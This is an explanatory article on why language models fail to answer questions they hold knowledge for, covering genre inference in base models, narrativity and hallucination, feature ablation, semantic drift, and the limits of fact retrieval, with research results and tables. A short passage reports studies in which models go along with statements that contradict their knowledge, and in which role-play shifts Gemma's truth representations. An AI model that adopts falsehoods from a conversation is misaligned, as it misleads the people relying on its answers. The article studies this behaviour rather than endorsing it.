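There is some evidence that base models represent something similar, the kind of person who is speaking. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the internal activity of two tuned models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to their usual assistant character. When the researchers shifted the matching base models' activity along this direction and gave them the opening of a self-description to finish, the models tended to write as helpful kinds of people and mentioned spiritual or religious purposes less often. The experiment concerned speakers rather than genres, and it does not show that a network multiplies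 and adds probabilities as the formula does.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a corpus is 90% fiction, 8% forum pages and 2% medical reference text. Suppose also that the question "Which vitamin can run low on metformin?" is 10 times as likely to occur in forum text, and 40 times as likely to occur in reference text, as in fiction.

Multiplying each share by the matching likelihood gives 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 for fiction, 0.08 × 10 = 0.80 for forums and 0.02 × 40 = 0.80 for reference text. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.50, gives genre probabilities of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. Fiction is slightly more probable than reference text, even though the question is far more typical of a reference work, because the corpus contains 45 times as much fiction as reference text.

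Now suppose that a continuation gives the right answer 0% of the time in fiction, 40% of the time on a forum and 80% of the time in reference text. The overall share of correct continuations is then

0.36 × 0 + 0.32 × 0.4 + 0.32 × 0.8 ≈ 0.38

The table compares this with two other cases. In the second row, the user types the question after "Q:" and ends the prompt with "A:". This layout makes the prompt ten times as likely in forum and reference text but no more likely in fiction. The third row has the same layout, but the reference text is assumed to lack the fact, which lowers its accuracy from 80% to 10%.

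| Case | Fiction | Forums | Medical reference | Correct continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 38% |
| "Q: … A:" layout | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 57% |
| Same layout, fact missing from reference text | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 24% |

The layout nearly eliminates stories, but it doesn't help the model choose between a forum and a reference work. About two thirds of the remaining errors in the second row are wrong forum answers, which imitate people who were mistaken. The genre probabilities stay the same in the third row, so the model writes just as many replies in confident reference prose, but most of them are now wrong. A better layout would not correct these errors, because the model never learned the fact.

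Real corpora have many more genres than this, and they overlap. An accuracy of zero is also a little too low for fiction, since a doctor in a novel might mention B12. The example nevertheless shows why a model can fail to give a fact it has learned. In the first row, the reference text contains the right answer, but the model writes in that genre less than a third of the time.

### Why a wrong turn sustains itself

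Each token that a model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. The model's own sentences therefore affect its later predictions in the same way as the user's question does. After the model has written a sentence s, the genre probabilities become

p(g | question, s) ∝ p(g | question) × p(s | question, g)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Continuing the invented example, suppose that the model follows the bare question with "Dr Hale took off his glasses and looked out at the rain", and that this sentence is 50 times as likely in fiction as in the other two genres. The probability of fiction rises from 0.36 to about 0.97, and the chance of a correct answer falls from 38% to about 2%. A second sentence of the same kind takes fiction above 0.999.

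If a model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, about 36% of its attempts will become stories, as the first row of the table implies. Each attempt soon settles into one genre and rarely leaves it, so the model does not drift towards stories in general. If the model always picks the most likely token, its attempts don't vary, and it may continue the question in the same wrong genre every time.

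Repetition is an extreme case. The University of New Mexico explainer on language models notes that a base model can loop through variations on one question when its settings make it nearly always choose the most likely token. Each repetition makes the text look more like a list of repetitions, which makes another one more likely.

Direct measurements of drift between genres are hard to find, but two experiments offer indirect evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025), researchers gave models from two older families, OPT and Pythia, a question and part of its answer, which was a series of documents in order. When the answer began with the second document, the models continued with the third and fourth and did not return to the first. When it contained the first and third, they continued with the fourth. They had trouble only when the last document came before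 the first, and then they eventually skipped some of the others. The models continued from whatever the text already contained, even when this left the answer incomplete.

The other experiment tested whether models go along with a statement that contradicts what they have learned. According to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), base models were generally at least as likely to do so as their tuned versions. The tuned Qwen3-8B was an exception, going along with such statements 18.1% more than its base model. Within the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models went along with the statements less often than smaller ones. One error in an answer could lead to more if a model's own false sentence has the same effect as someone else's, but the experiment didn't test this because the researchers supplied the statements.

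### What base models have written

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human demonstrations and rankings. The Decoder, a technology news site, reproduced both models' outputs. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 responded with four more requests to explain things to a six-year-old, covering gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. InstructGPT wrote one sentence about people going to the moon and sending back pictures.

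In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said that GPT-3 was trying to guess how the text would continue if it came from "a random webpage". A page with one request on it may well be a worksheet or a list of writing exercises, where the next line is another request. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* gives the same explanation for why base models respond to questions with more questions.

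GPT-3 also continued longer prompts in their own genre. Given a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list, it supplied the next step of the recipe, baking the dish for 20 to 25 minutes. The prompt contained every ingredient, so the failure can't have come from a lack of knowledge. Given a news report about unemployment and asked for two bullet points, it continued the report, adding new figures and a quotation from an economist.

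OpenAI suggests that the later training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because that training used less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining. People preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's even when GPT-3's prompt began with a passage designed to make it follow instructions. The text around a request can therefore change what a base model writes without making the model as useful as a tuned one.

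In one example from this period, a user asked GPT-3 what causes the "anxiety lump" that people feel in the chest under stress. The user began the question with "ELI5" ("explain like I'm five"), a label common on Reddit. GPT-3 opened with "ANSWER:" and a chatty promise to explain fully, much as a forum user might. A few sentences later, the text had become a web article, with a stated goal and a list of stressful life events under a heading. GPT-3 did attempt an answer, but it changed genre on the way, so the tendency to stay in one genre has exceptions.

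Recent base models produce similar output. In April 2026, the University of New Mexico tested Ministral-3-8B-Base, which the French company Mistral had released in December 2025. This model turned the request for three causes of the First World War into a homework-help page. The printed output includes a user name and number, a time and date in November 2013, a heading for one answer, and the name of the person who answered, but no causes of the war.

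People choose examples like these to make a point, so the examples show that the behaviour occurs but not how often. GPT-3 and Ministral continued their prompts as lists, recipes, news, articles and forum pages. A story is just as possible according to the genre account, but there are very few published cases of a base model answering a specialist question with one. The Dr Hale example is therefore better read as an illustration than as a typical output.

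### How often current base models answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, provide one of the few counts of how often base models try to answer a question instead of continuing the text. They gave six models 500 competition mathematics questions, without any layout or instructions, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output tried to answer, regardless of the answer's quality. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models tried every time, while DeepSeek-V3-Base, a much larger model with 685 billion parameters, did so least often.

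The Llama and DeepSeek models tried to answer more often when the question came inside a description of a conversation between a user and an assistant. The same description badly hurt Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On five mathematics tests, this model averaged 38.2% with the bare question, 26.5% with Qwen's own chat layout, 23.8% with four worked examples, and 0.0% with the description.

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining text included questions joined directly to their answers. Alibaba did use question-and-answer pairs from a chat model when pretraining Qwen2.5-Math, but the direct joining is Liu and colleagues' hypothesis. The hypothesis fits the formula well. If a solution directly follows nearly every bare mathematics question in a corpus, a bare question is strong evidence that a solution comes next, and an unfamiliar introduction may only weaken that evidence. The same layout may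 not prompt an answer from a model trained on different text.

This makes "base model" a less exact description than it used to be. The chatbot output now in web text could make newer base models answer more readily, though the mere presence of assistant conversations in a corpus may not be enough. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) compared how models report on themselves, using Pythia, whose corpus predates the spread of assistant transcripts, and OLMo 2, whose corpus contains some. The researchers expected a difference but found none, and the behaviour of a small OLMo base model stayed flat over four trillion tokens of training. Self-reporting is narrower than question answering, so this result doesn't contradict the explanation for Qwen.

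Other developers still find base models awkward to question. The developers of Lucie-7B, an open multilingual model, released two tuned versions partly because people could not judge the base model by talking to it (*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, 2025). *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) also observes that base models often need carefully written prompts to produce what they learned in pretraining.

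Liu and colleagues used questions from mathematics competitions, which are closer to specialist questions than a question about the moon landing is. There seems to be no comparable count for medicine or law.

### Small models trained only on stories

A model trained only on stories is the extreme case. TinyStories, which Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li introduced in 2023, contains short children's stories that larger language models wrote from a template. Very small models trained on it can write surprisingly coherent stories, which other researchers often credited to the simple, childlike language.

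Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested that explanation in *Readability ≠ Learnability* (2025). They produced two collections of stories from templates that differed only in vocabulary, one with the child-friendly vocabulary of TinyStories and the other with vocabulary for college-educated adults. They then trained models with 262,000 to 33 million parameters on these and other texts. Each model continued 50-token openings, and Llama 3.1 70B scored the results for coherence.

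The largest of the models trained on adult stories continued such stories about as coherently as Llama 3.1 70B did, so coherence did not require easy language. Success was more closely related to how predictable the text was, which Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured by counting the distinct short sequences of words in each collection. Stories written from a template repeat many more sequences than web pages do. Still, the small models produced many sequences that were not in the training text, so they weren't simply copying it.

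The models' continuations were much less coherent when the opening came from a collection they were not trained on, even when a model trained on adult stories had to continue a children's story. The main exception was transfer between TinyStories and its close imitation. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick did not try training on a mix of the collections, which might have made the models less brittle.

The formula predicts that a specialist question will always produce a story, because fiction has a probability of 1 whatever the question is. But it assumes that the model predicts the text well, and these models do so only for text very similar to their training data. A question about metformin might produce an incoherent passage instead. This is a guess, because the experiment used the openings of texts rather than questions. In either case, the model would have no medical knowledge, and no change in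 the prompt could supply it.

### Tuned models after further training

Further training can make a tuned model less likely to respond to a question with an answer. Developers sometimes continue pretraining a tuned model on raw text from a specialist field, which trains it to predict documents again. *IKnow* (2025) describes a decline in instruction-following during such training and proposes a way around it. Its experiments used models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the effect may differ in larger ones.

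*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* found low to moderate forgetting after continued pretraining on a specialist field, with slightly less in larger models. It suggests that current methods avoid much of the severe forgetting that earlier researchers reported. Neither result is specific to stories, and a model that follows instructions less well might just as easily ignore a word limit as continue a question as a story.

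Training on questions and answers can also change the form of a model's output. *InstructReplay* (2026) further trained three tuned models on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs from two specialist fields. The answers in these pairs averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. After the training, scores on four benchmarks that require written answers fell by 35 points on average. Scores on MMLU, which was scored by the probability of each option, stayed within three points of where they started.

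In one example, the original model wrote a letter in lower case, as the prompt required. The retrained model wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", with a capital P. It had taken on the short, direct form of its latest training text. Across 60 retrained models, those whose answers shortened most also tended to lose the most accuracy. The steady MMLU scores suggest that they lost much less of their knowledge.

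## Are story-like answers more often false?

In several collections of chat replies, the ones labelled as hallucinations read somewhat more like stories than the truthful ones. This doesn't establish that storytelling makes answers false. Many of the labels mark personal anecdotes, some of which may be true, and removing the parts of a model that respond to stories hasn't made models consistently more truthful.

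### The claim that hallucination is storytelling

In psychiatry, confabulation means producing false memories without intending to deceive. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confabulation* that language models' hallucinations are similar. People who lack some of the information they need often fill the gap with details that make a consistent story. Sui and colleagues propose that models similarly tend to arrange information into a coherent story even when there is too little of it. They think this tendency could be useful, because people rely on stories to persuade, explain and make sense of their own lives.

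Other researchers use "confabulation" differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for errors that nothing short of retraining the model can fix, as opposed to errors a model makes even though it can answer an equivalent question. The distinction is about whether the model has the fact, not whether its answer is story-like.

To test their claim, Sui and colleagues trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had marked as stories or non-stories. It gives each text a narrativity score from 0 to 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the text is a story. Given one story and one non-story, classifiers of this kind scored the story higher roughly 81–85% of the time. The researchers then scored replies from three collections. FaithDial contains replies that people wrote, BEGIN contains replies from people and from three older models, and HaluEval pairs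 true replies with false ones that ChatGPT wrote.

| Collection | Truthful | Partly hallucinated | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.518 | 0.606 | 0.620 |
| BEGIN | 0.561 | 0.612 | 0.658 |
| HaluEval | 0.638 | – | 0.655 |

The hallucinated replies are the most story-like on average in every collection. The gap is a little over half a standard deviation in FaithDial and BEGIN, but only about a tenth of one in HaluEval.

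Sui and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a reply is a hallucination from its narrativity x:

P(hallucination) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.368 + 0.631x))

At x = 0 this gives 1/(1 + e^−0.368) ≈ 0.59, and at x = 1 it gives 1/(1 + e^−0.999) ≈ 0.73. A text that is certainly a story is 14 percentage points more likely to be a hallucination than one with no trace of a story. Most replies are much closer together. In FaithDial, the average truthful reply gets a probability of 0.67 and the average hallucinated one gets 0.68.

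The probability is high even at x = 0 because about 68% of the 43,842 replies in the regression counted as hallucinations, including partial ones. That total matches all three collections combined, although Sui and colleagues mention only FaithDial and BEGIN when describing the result. They suspect that counting partial hallucinations makes the association look weaker than it is. The coefficient of 0.631 is more than ten times its standard error, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance, but narrativity alone would be almost useless for identifying false replies.

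### What counted as a hallucination

*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) is based on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one person, the "wizard", used a short Wikipedia passage to talk with someone curious about the topic. For *FaithDial*, crowdworkers labeled the wizard's replies and rewrote the bad ones. Sui and colleagues scored the original, human-written replies, so their largest comparison of hallucinated and truthful text doesn't directly measure what language models write.

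The labels also don't show whether a reply is false. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), which Sui and colleagues cite for BEGIN, counts a reply as a hallucination if the passage doesn't fully support it, even if the reply is true. This includes personal opinions, feelings and experiences. In one FaithDial conversation, a person who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard replies that they love surfing, and later mentions a hidden cove nearby with great waves. The first reply is labelled a partial hallucination and the second a full one, though the person who wrote them may have been a surfer.

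Personal disclosures made up 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, and 56.2% and 61.5% in two similar collections. A classifier trained on Reddit stories would probably give a first-person anecdote a high score, so the score and the hallucination label partly measure the same thing. More recent evaluations have a similar problem. *Hallucination or Creativity* (2026) used GPT 5.1 to check stories about scientific papers, and the model marked harmless additions as hallucinations only because the papers didn't mention them.

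The truthful replies used from FaithDial are also unusual. Sui and colleagues used only replies that the crowdworkers rewrote, and Dziri and colleagues told the crowdworkers to rewrite a truthful reply only if it was vague or uncooperative. A vague reply such as "That's nice" contains no story, so these replies probably made the truthful group less story-like on average.

In BEGIN, some of the gap may come from differences between models. On Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-2 hallucinated in 81% of its replies and CTRL in 36%. CTRL's training had discouraged pronouns, which people need to talk about themselves, and CTRL often copied large parts of the passage. Pooling the two models' replies would produce a correlation between anecdotes and hallucination even if neither caused the other.

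HaluEval is closer to a comparison of true and false statements. Its hallucinated replies score only 0.017 higher on average than its truthful ones, and the order reverses at the top of the range, where a quarter of the truthful replies score above 0.768 and a quarter of the hallucinated ones above 0.759. The gap may be small because of how the dataset was made. According to *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote the false samples on instruction, and after filtering they looked "highly similar" to the true ones. Falsehoods written on instruction may not resemble a model's unintended errors.

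Length could also explain part of the association, since a longer reply has more room for a story and for a mistake. The regression's only predictor is narrativity, so it can't separate the effect of narrativity from that of length. Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies were more coherent, but narrativity explained very little of the variation in coherence (a pseudo-R² of 0.004). They explicitly decline to say that narrativity causes coherence.

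The conversations provide some evidence about genre. Experts judged 62% of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia to be at least partly hallucinated. After training on this dataset, GPT-2 hallucinated even more than the people had, mostly by making personal disclosures. The model was imitating the way people talk about themselves, so a gap in its knowledge of surfing isn't needed to explain why it would claim surfing as a hobby.

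### Removing the parts of a model that respond to stories

A correlation can't show whether narrative causes errors, but an experiment that makes a model less inclined to tell stories can test this more directly. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran one on three base models, GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*.

Narrativity in this study is the average of three ratings from 1 to 5. Agency is how much a passage follows particular characters, event sequencing is how clearly one thing happens after another, and world building is how easily a reader can imagine being there. The passages came from 18 genres, including story-like ones such as novels, fairy tales and memoirs, and others such as legal contracts, scientific abstracts and Supreme Court decisions. Three people had rated 394 of the passages. Three language models, whose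 ratings agreed closely with the human ones, rated another 13,530.

Liu and colleagues then looked for components that were more active in passages with higher ratings. They examined attention heads, which move information between tokens; neurons, the individual units in a model's other layers; and features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable in the text.

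A component qualified if the correlation between its average activity and the narrativity ratings was at least 0.5. This produced 695 features in GPT-2, 2,529 in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama, which was less than 1% of the features in each case. To remove a set S of features, Liu and colleagues subtracted their contributions from the model's activity x at each token:

x′ = x − Σ_j z_j d_j, for every feature j in S

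where z_j is how active feature j is and d_j is the direction in which it pushes the model's activity. This kind of removal is called ablation. For comparison, they also removed ten random sets of the same size.

Removing the selected features made the models worse at predicting text in the 394 passages with human ratings, which had been kept out of the search. The damage was greater in more story-like passages, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.86 between damage and rating, compared with 0.07 or less for random features. The results were somewhat weaker for neurons (0.65 to 0.84), and attention heads had little or no effect of this kind.

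The removal also changed what the models wrote. Liu and colleagues gave Gemma and Llama 450 pairs of prompts, one for a story and one for an explanation on the same topic. They left out GPT-2 because it couldn't reliably write coherent text. Removing the selected features lowered the average agency score across all the prompts by 1.86 points in Gemma and 1.53 in Llama, while random removal lowered it by 0.36 and 0.06. Event sequencing and world building scores also fell by at least a point in both models.

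When prompted for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact Llama model wrote about a cyclist who swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off. With the features most closely related to agency removed, it began, "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience," then gave the first step, identifying the problem. With the event features removed, it wrote about a boy called John who has a flat tyre and wants to go to the park, but very little happens to him. With the world-building features removed, it wrote an ordinary story.

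The effects of the three groups of features overlap. Removing the agency features reduced event sequencing more than removing the event features did. Automatically generated descriptions suggest that many features respond to punctuation and sentence endings. Stories usually have shorter sentences than contracts or court decisions, so some of these features probably detect short sentences. When the features were removed, 13% of Gemma's outputs and 14% of Llama's were repetitive or nearly empty, compared with about 7% when random features were removed. Excluding such outputs did not change the main result.

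### Did less storytelling mean fewer errors?

If models hallucinate because they fill gaps with stories, removing these features should make them favour true answers. Liu and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, FaithDial and BEGIN, a different collection from the one Sui and colleagues used under that name. They also used two tests of story comprehension. XStoryCloze asks for the right ending to a short story, and CosmosQA asks about events in personal blogs. Their control was OpenBookQA, which asks science questions and supplies a relevant fact.

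The table shows each model's accuracy before removal and the change after it, in percentage points relative to random removal. The ± figures are 95% intervals.

| Test | Chance | Gemma before | Gemma change | Llama before | Llama change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 22.6 | 25.0 | +2.8 ± 2.2 | 28.9 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
| FaithDial | 50 | 67.6 | −2.0 ± 1.2 | 68.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| BEGIN | 45.6 | 85.5 | +0.5 ± 1.6 | 85.8 | +0.5 ± 1.4 |
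| XStoryCloze (English) | 50 | 82.7 | −9.1 ± 2.3 | 85.0 | −6.4 ± 1.9 |
| CosmosQA | 25 | 42.6 | −2.8 ± 2.2 | 81.2 | −1.6 ± 0.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 69.4 | +2.6 ± 2.5 | 86.9 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |

The features clearly matter for completing stories, but their role in hallucination is much less certain. The gain on TruthfulQA appeared in both models and supports the theory, but it was little more than 20 of the 817 questions. Both models also started close to chance, perhaps partly because Liu and colleagues left out the sample questions and answers that testers normally put at the start of the prompt.

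On FaithDial, by contrast, Gemma became less likely to prefer the faithful reply. This fits poorly with the theory. Sui and colleagues found their largest gap in narrativity on FaithDial, and many of its hallucinations are personal anecdotes, so removing features related to characters and events should have been most likely to help there. On BEGIN, neither model's preference changed significantly.

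Liu and colleagues did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons. They tested three kinds of component on nine tests (counting XStoryCloze as four, one for each language) in two models, which makes 54 comparisons. With a 5% threshold, about three of these would look significant by luck if nothing had any effect. The widths of the intervals suggest p-values of roughly 0.01 and 0.03 for the two gains on TruthfulQA, and about 0.001 for Gemma's fall on FaithDial. A strict correction for just the six feature results on hallucination would require a p-value below about 0.008. Of these three results, only the fall would pass, although two gains in the same direction are better evidence than either one alone.

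All three hallucination tests also used fixed options, and Liu and colleagues point out that a shift towards the truthful reply doesn't show that the model would hallucinate less when writing freely. They also suggest that the results may be mixed because the tests measure different things. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, while FaithDial and BEGIN test whether replies stay close to a source. Story features may make a model more likely to repeat folklore without making it more likely to go beyond a Wikipedia passage.

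### Long answers that begin true and turn false

An answer can also become false without becoming a story. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) studied what they call semantic drift, in which a long text strays from its subject or the truth. They had Meta's 2023 model LLaMa2-70B write 500 biographies, each from a prompt that presented the text as a Wikipedia article. Another model split the biographies into individual facts, and an automated pipeline checked each one against Wikipedia.

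For each biography, they looked for the point k that best divides correct facts from incorrect ones:

drift score = max over k of ½ × (share of the first k facts that are correct + share of the remaining facts that are wrong)

In their example, 88% of the first 8 facts are correct and 78% of the rest are wrong, so the score is 0.83. A score of 1 means every correct fact comes before every incorrect one. Because the score uses the division that gives the highest value, even facts in random order would usually score above 0.5. Spataru and colleagues therefore shuffled the facts in the biographies that scored at least 0.75, which were over 40% of the total, and found that a shuffled version scored at least as high less than 2% of the time.

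The average drift score was 0.78. Larger models got more facts right but drifted just as much. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMa2 scored 0.76, and GPT-4 scored 0.78. In 37% of the biographies, the dividing point fell within the first tenth of the facts.

Stopping early made the text more accurate but also much shorter. The table shows the results under several stopping rules. The "facts kept" column gives the share of the original text's correct facts that remained.

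| LLaMa2-70B stops | Facts per biography | Correct (%) | Correct facts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the length limit | 43.9 | 44.6 | 100 |
| When ending the text is among its 5 likeliest next tokens | 14.5 | 58.0 | 42.7 |
| When ending the text is among its 10 likeliest next tokens | 5.4 | 70.3 | 18.9 |
| When its sentences agree much less with other samples | 9.7 | 70.2 | 34.7 |
| At the dividing point itself | 10.0 | 81.7 | 41.8 |

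The last rule can't be used in practice because it requires knowing which facts are true. The second-to-last rule compares each sentence with three other biographies of the same person by the same model. It keeps nearly twice as many correct facts as the third rule at the same accuracy, but takes far more computing. Spataru and colleagues also let the model query a second model that could look up facts. One query per biography left accuracy almost unchanged, at 43.9%, partly because the first model couldn't handle the second model's mistakes.

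Some of the texts got stuck repeating themselves, while others remained good encyclopedia prose throughout. One biography of a rugby player gave a single correct fact and then listed the wrong clubs and leagues, with no scenes, dialogue or anecdotes. Spataru and colleagues describe a drifting model as having run out of correct facts, which would make this a failure of knowledge. Biographies also tend to open with the facts that most sources repeat, such as a person's occupation, so the later facts may be wrong partly because they are harder. Under the genre-inference account, the model would continue writing encyclopedia prose whether or not it had anything true to write.

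The accuracy figures are out of date, but later work has found a related pattern. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated responses tend to be longer and vary more in length, and that simple length measures often detect them as well as much more sophisticated methods. It suggests a "snowball effect" in which early errors lead to further ones. But long answers may also contain more errors just because they make more claims, so the link with length doesn't by itself show that one error causes the next.

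### Role-play and explicit fiction

Fiction in a prompt could also make later answers false. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* by looking at the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model. They asked the model yes/no questions on subjects such as basic science and recorded its activity after each possible answer. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to use this activity to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

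To summarise the results, they used a margin:

margin = Σ (probe score for the correct answer − probe score for the incorrect answer)

with the sum taken over all the questions. A positive margin means that the probe generally separates true from false, and a negative one means that it has them the wrong way round.

Lampinen and colleagues' first probe failed when the conversation opened with an announcement that it was "opposite day". The margin became negative, so the probe may have been tracking the expected answer instead of the true one. The researchers therefore included opposite-day examples when they trained the probe for their main experiments.

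Even the improved probe reversed after role-play. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma two conversations it had not written and presented the model's turns in them as its own. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Afterwards, the probe's margin was negative for questions on the conversation's topic but stayed positive for general questions. Gemma's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general factual questions. The chakra result is easier to interpret because people disagree about the correct answers to questions about machine consciousness.

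Explicit stories changed the margin much less than the role-play did. In these tests, the user asked for a science-fiction story, the conversation showed the model supplying one, and the questions followed. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, and one about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. In another conversation, two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, and the signal switched back and forth with the speaker.

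Fictional content alone therefore seems to matter less than whether the text presents the model as the person making the claims. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as the model playing a role, and they doubt that its underlying knowledge changes. The evidence is still thin, as they used only two stories and a handful of conversations. They also asked the questions after the story had ended, so the experiment doesn't show how accurately a model would answer a medical question in the middle of a scene. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, which may have been worse at following a long conversation.

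## Why can a model hold a fact and still fail to answer a question about it?

A model can hold a fact and still fail to answer a question about it because pretraining teaches the model to produce the fact after the words that preceded it in the training text, and a question leaves out most of those words. In experiments with invented people, models that could recite the biographies in their training text answered fewer than one in ten questions about them. Training on several biographies of each person, with different wording and a different order of facts, almost eliminated the problem. Researchers have found milder versions of this failure in models trained on ordinary text, but it is still unclear how much difference genre makes.

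### Reciting a biography and answering a question

Suppose a corpus contains just one text about an invented pharmacist: "Tessa Marlow Quint was born on 9 May 1968. She grew up in Dundee. She studied pharmacy at the University of Leeds. She works for Harrow Biologics."

A model that has gone through this text many times will complete "She works for" with "Harrow Biologics", as long as the rest of the biography comes first. Pretraining has raised the probability

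P("Harrow Biologics" | her name, birth date, home town and degree, then "She works for")

The question "Which company does Tessa Marlow Quint work for?" depends on a different one:

P("Harrow Biologics" | "Which company does Tessa Marlow Quint work for?")

Nothing in the training objective directly raises the second probability. The model could predict the biography perfectly using a rule such as "someone born on 9 May 1968 who grew up in Dundee works for Harrow Biologics". That rule doesn't use her name, which is all the question supplies.

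In this kind of failure, the model may write a well-formed answer, such as "Tessa Marlow Quint works for Ashdown Pharmaceuticals", that names the wrong company. This differs from continuing the question as a forum page, and a better layout wouldn't necessarily help.

### One biography or several

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) created biographies of 100,000 invented people to study this problem. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and city of work. A program built each sentence from one of about 50 templates and drew the facts at random, except that the city of work depended on the employer.

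Rules like the one about Dundee would work well on this text. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, or about one for every 1.5 people, and at least 100 possible birth cities. A date and a city together therefore identify almost everyone.

Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. Fine-tuning taught the models how to interpret the questions, but the test answers had to come from the biographies.

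The models predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with more than 99% accuracy, but they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of their correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A larger model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the text. So did models trained on more natural biographies written by a Llama model.

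The result changed completely when each person had more than one version of their biography:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the standard order | 9.7 |
| One, with the facts in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41 |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

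Changing the order of the facts helped more than changing the wording. If each version puts a different fact after the name, a rule that starts from the birth date often can't be applied because the date hasn't appeared yet, while the name is always available. Using a single random order per person doesn't have this effect, because the model still has only one sequence to learn for each biography. Adding French translations also raised accuracy, to about 40%.

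Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes to find where in a biography the model's internal activity began to encode each fact. When the model was trained on one version of each person's biography, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. When the model was trained on five reworded and reordered versions, the probe was almost 100% accurate at the start of the biography, when the model had processed little more than the person's name. Training on varied text had linked the employer to the person's name, and the model needs that link to answer a question about where the person works.

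Repeating the name had a similar effect. When each person's biography appeared in two wordings, both in the standard order, a probe near the start of the biography identified the employer 3.0% of the time. Replacing every "she" or "he" with the person's full name raised this to 99.6%. Genre may therefore affect what a model can answer partly through how often texts repeat names, since a memoir might call its subject "she" for pages while a directory repeats the name in every entry. This is only a guess, though, because all the texts in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment were biographies.

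When Allen-Zhu and Li gave varied biographies to only some of the people, whom they called celebrities, accuracy also rose for the people with just one biography. The models seem to have learned a general way of attaching facts to names and applied it to everyone. This makes the results less discouraging for real corpora, where a few people and subjects have thousands of pages and most have very few.

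*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses the biographies and agrees that models need enough variation in the text to acquire knowledge instead of just memorising sentences. It also cites earlier evidence that relatively small models trained on this kind of text store and use facts much as large models do. That similarity matters because training a model the size of GPT-5 from scratch for these experiments would be too expensive.

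### Adding questions early or late

It also helped to train models on the biographies and on questions about half of the people at the same time. With one biography per person, models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained this way correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, compared with 9.7% when the questions came after the biographies. With the more natural biographies, models trained on both together answered 77.7% correctly.

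The models first learned the answers to the questions in their training text, then improved on the biographies of those people, and only later began to answer questions about anyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers. Questions made up 80% of the entries in the mixture, and a lower share gave worse results. By comparison, only 2% of the tokens used to train the first Llama models came from Stack Exchange. The experiment shows that early questions can help, but it doesn't show that the small amount of question-and-answer text in an ordinary web corpus would help as much.

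*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) confirms that the timing matters and adds that the exact form of the request does too. It compares two models that learned the same facts, including capitals, currencies, populations, company founders and birth years, from plain statements. One had earlier practice with several forms of request, and the other had seen only statements. Both gave the facts almost perfectly when the prompt was a statement of the kind they had trained on.

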